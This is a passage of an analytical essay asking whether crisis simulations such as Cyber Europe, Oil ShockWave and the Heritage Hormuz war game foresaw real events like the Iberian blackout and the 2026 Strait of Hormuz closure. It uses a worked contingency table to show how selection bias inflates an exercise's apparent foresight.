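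A crisis exercise limited to banks might have missed the shop closures, which were the most important part of this crisis. The banks could have practiced switching to their backup servers and declared success even though shops would still have been closed. Cyber Europe could not have revealed this problem either, because ENISA's target organizations did not include retailers, railways or banks.

### What counts as the same coordination failure?

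Cyber Europe exposed problems with coordination between countries. Energy companies reported attacks to their national authorities, but observers saw no evidence that they shared information with companies elsewhere in Europe. In a simulated incident involving gas storage in two countries, there was no procedure for activating emergency measures across the border. Cybersecurity authorities also struggled to judge how an attack would affect the energy supply.

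ENTSO-E's experts also called for better coordination after the blackout, but they meant a different kind, so this should not count as a successful forecast. "Coordination" is such a broad term that almost any exercise will seem to have predicted almost any crisis. The collapse took 32 seconds, too little time for anyone to prevent it by calling another operator. The relevant failure happened earlier, when companies set up protective equipment in ways that did not suit the system as a whole. A company that shared every warning about hackers could still have had the wrong voltage settings.

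After Cyber Europe, ENISA listed eight lessons with owners and deadlines. All eight were about how to run the exercise, such as giving players information earlier and building a dashboard to track injects. Its findings also include the missing gas procedure, but no one was assigned to fix it. ENISA explains that it can usually only suggest good practice, and companies and governments have to make the changes themselves. Of the players who answered its survey, 92% felt that the exercise had significantly improved their readiness. This measures their confidence, and the blackout did not test the skills they had practiced.

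The next edition, in 2026, included ransomware attacks on transport authorities and ticketing services, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. A cybersecurity agency would not normally be expected to rehearse voltage control. Portugal's aviation regulator responded more directly, recommending that airports and the companies that use them hold joint simulations of energy and technology failures (The Portugal News, 2025).

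### Two oil games and the Strait of Hormuz

In June 2005, former senior US officials played a cabinet facing a sudden loss of oil in an exercise called Oil ShockWave. Two groups worried about American dependence on oil, Securing America's Future Energy and the National Commission on Energy Policy, organized it. Robert Gates, who became defense secretary the following year, played the national security adviser. In the scenario, unrest in Nigeria and terrorist attacks in Saudi Arabia and Alaska removed about 3.5 million barrels a day from the market, roughly 4% of world supply, and the price rose from $58 a barrel to $161.

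The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, chose a trigger closer to the later crisis. In its 2007 war game, Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Experts proposed responses, including military action and the release of emergency oil stocks. Economists estimated the effects with a model of the US economy and concluded that the right policies would remove nearly all of the economic damage.

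The Strait of Hormuz became largely impassable for tankers after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had normally passed through it, almost six times the loss in the 2005 game Oil ShockWave, although pipelines could carry some of that oil another way. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose above $100 a barrel in March, but in the first month its futures price stayed well below the game's $161, which is roughly $270 in 2026 money.

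The organizers of Oil ShockWave therefore assumed a smaller loss of oil and a larger effect on price than occurred in the real crisis. The difference is partly because prices also depend on how long traders expect a disruption to last and how much oil is in storage. The organizers also chose the $161 price in advance, as Dark Winter's organizers did with the infection rate, so it was an assumption of the game rather than a finding.

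In March the allied governments in the International Energy Agency quickly agreed to release 400 million barrels from their stocks, the largest release in the agency's history. That equals only 20 days of normal traffic through the strait, and governments cannot pump it all out at once, so the release could ease the shortage while ships waited but could not replace the route.

The Heritage result looks too optimistic here. A model can show that the damage disappears if the strait reopens and oil reaches the market on schedule, but meeting that schedule is difficult. In 2026, prices stayed high after the stock release, and tanker traffic was still far below normal weeks later. The participants in Oil ShockWave were more pessimistic about quick remedies and came closer to the truth, even though their scenario got the locations and volume of the disruption wrong.

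It is difficult to establish whether anyone acted on the games. In December 2007 Congress raised fuel economy standards for cars, which Securing America's Future Energy had campaigned for, but high gasoline prices and climate policy were also pushing Congress to do so. The later boom in American shale oil reduced imports more than the standards did, and drillers would have pursued it without any war game. The boom did not protect American drivers from oil prices, which the world market sets.

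### The exercises nobody remembers

People compare these five exercises with real crises because the crises later happened. This selection after the fact makes exercises look more predictive than they are. If Covid-19 had never appeared, few people would have had reason to request the 73-page Crimson Contagion file. The person who obtained it under the freedom of information law asked for it in May 2020, after the pandemic had begun.

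Calculating a hit rate requires a count of all exercises, including those with no matching event. Suppose officials list 100 possible crises and rehearse 40 of them. Over the next decade, ten of the 100 occur.

| | Occurred | Did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rehearsed** | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| **Not rehearsed** | 4 | 56 | 60 |

Only six of the 40 rehearsed crises occurred, or 15%. A journalist who starts from the ten real crises will find that officials had rehearsed six of them, and may credit the officials with remarkable foresight because the other 34 exercises would not make the news.

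The 15% shows foresight only if it is higher than the rate in the second row, for crises that nobody rehearsed. Four of those 60 crises occurred, or about 7%, so the officials in this example chose better than chance. If four rehearsed crises and six unrehearsed ones had occurred, both rates would have been 10%. The officials would then have shown no foresight, although the journalist could still have reported four rehearsed crises that occurred.

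The same illusion can arise within a single exercise that has many details. If a scenario contains 20 details and each has a 20% chance of resembling the real event, four will match on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The 47 days in Crimson Contagion are probably a coincidence of this kind. The scenario's use of China was more reasonable, since its H7N9 strain had already infected people there.

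The result also depends on how strictly someone defines a match. All five exercises could count, because each involved a pandemic, an energy emergency or a shortage of oil. Requiring the right trigger as well would rule out both influenza exercises, Cyber Europe and Oil ShockWave. That would leave only the Heritage game, whose conclusion about the remedy looks the weakest. Judges would have to write down their definition before the crisis to avoid choosing one that gives the answer they want.

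No public body keeps the full list of exercises that such a calculation requires. Many exercises are secret, and organizers have little reason to publicize those that no similar crisis followed. But some of these are still remembered. Dark Winter remains famous even though smallpox has not returned, because its story was frightening and its players were prominent. An exercise's fame is therefore no better a guide to its accuracy than its resemblance to a later crisis.

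### When preventing a failure spoils the score

Organizers can fairly reply that an exercise may succeed by preventing the failure it exposed. If players discover that a hospital's generator contract has expired and the hospital renews it, the next blackout may do no harm there, and a simple scoring system would then count the exercise as a false alarm. Such scoring could give the most useful exercises the lowest hit rates.

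An exercise can prevent a predicted problem only if the problem is something its participants can change. No exercise in London could have stopped a coronavirus from emerging, and no oil game in Washington could have controlled what Iran would do. If the virus or the blockade never comes, that is not evidence that the exercise worked. If the predicted problem was a missing contract, an outdated plan or an unclear chain of command, the exercise could plausibly have prevented it.

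It also requires evidence that somebody fixed the problem. That evidence is missing for most of the Cygnus recommendations, and GridEx's repeated recommendations raise similar doubt about whether anyone fixed the problems it identified.

A British exercise on Ebola shows that even a promising case can be hard to assess. In March 2015, officials tested whether four hospital centers could handle several patients at once. The centers were confident about treating one patient but much less confident about treating more. Shortly afterwards, the health service began a program for dangerous infectious diseases that led to new treatment centers with eight beds in total. Britain had only three Ebola cases during the epidemic and no onward spread. The emergency described in the exercise never happened, so the good outcome does not show that the new beds were needed or would have been enough.

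Better evidence would come from comparing organizations that fixed a problem with similar ones that did not. Suppose 20 hospitals hold the same exercise and all find they have no guaranteed fuel delivery. Ten sign a contract and ten put it off. In the next long blackout, one hospital with a contract runs out of fuel, compared with six without one. If the hospitals were otherwise alike, the contracts probably prevented about five failures, and the exercise helped by revealing the problem.

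The Spanish payment data allow a rough version of this comparison. Shops with generators and offline card payments kept much more of their business than shops without them. But large stores differ from small ones in many other ways, and nobody has shown that an exercise persuaded the large stores to buy generators. To credit an exercise with prevention, investigators would need a dated record, made before the blackout, of who changed what because of the exercise.
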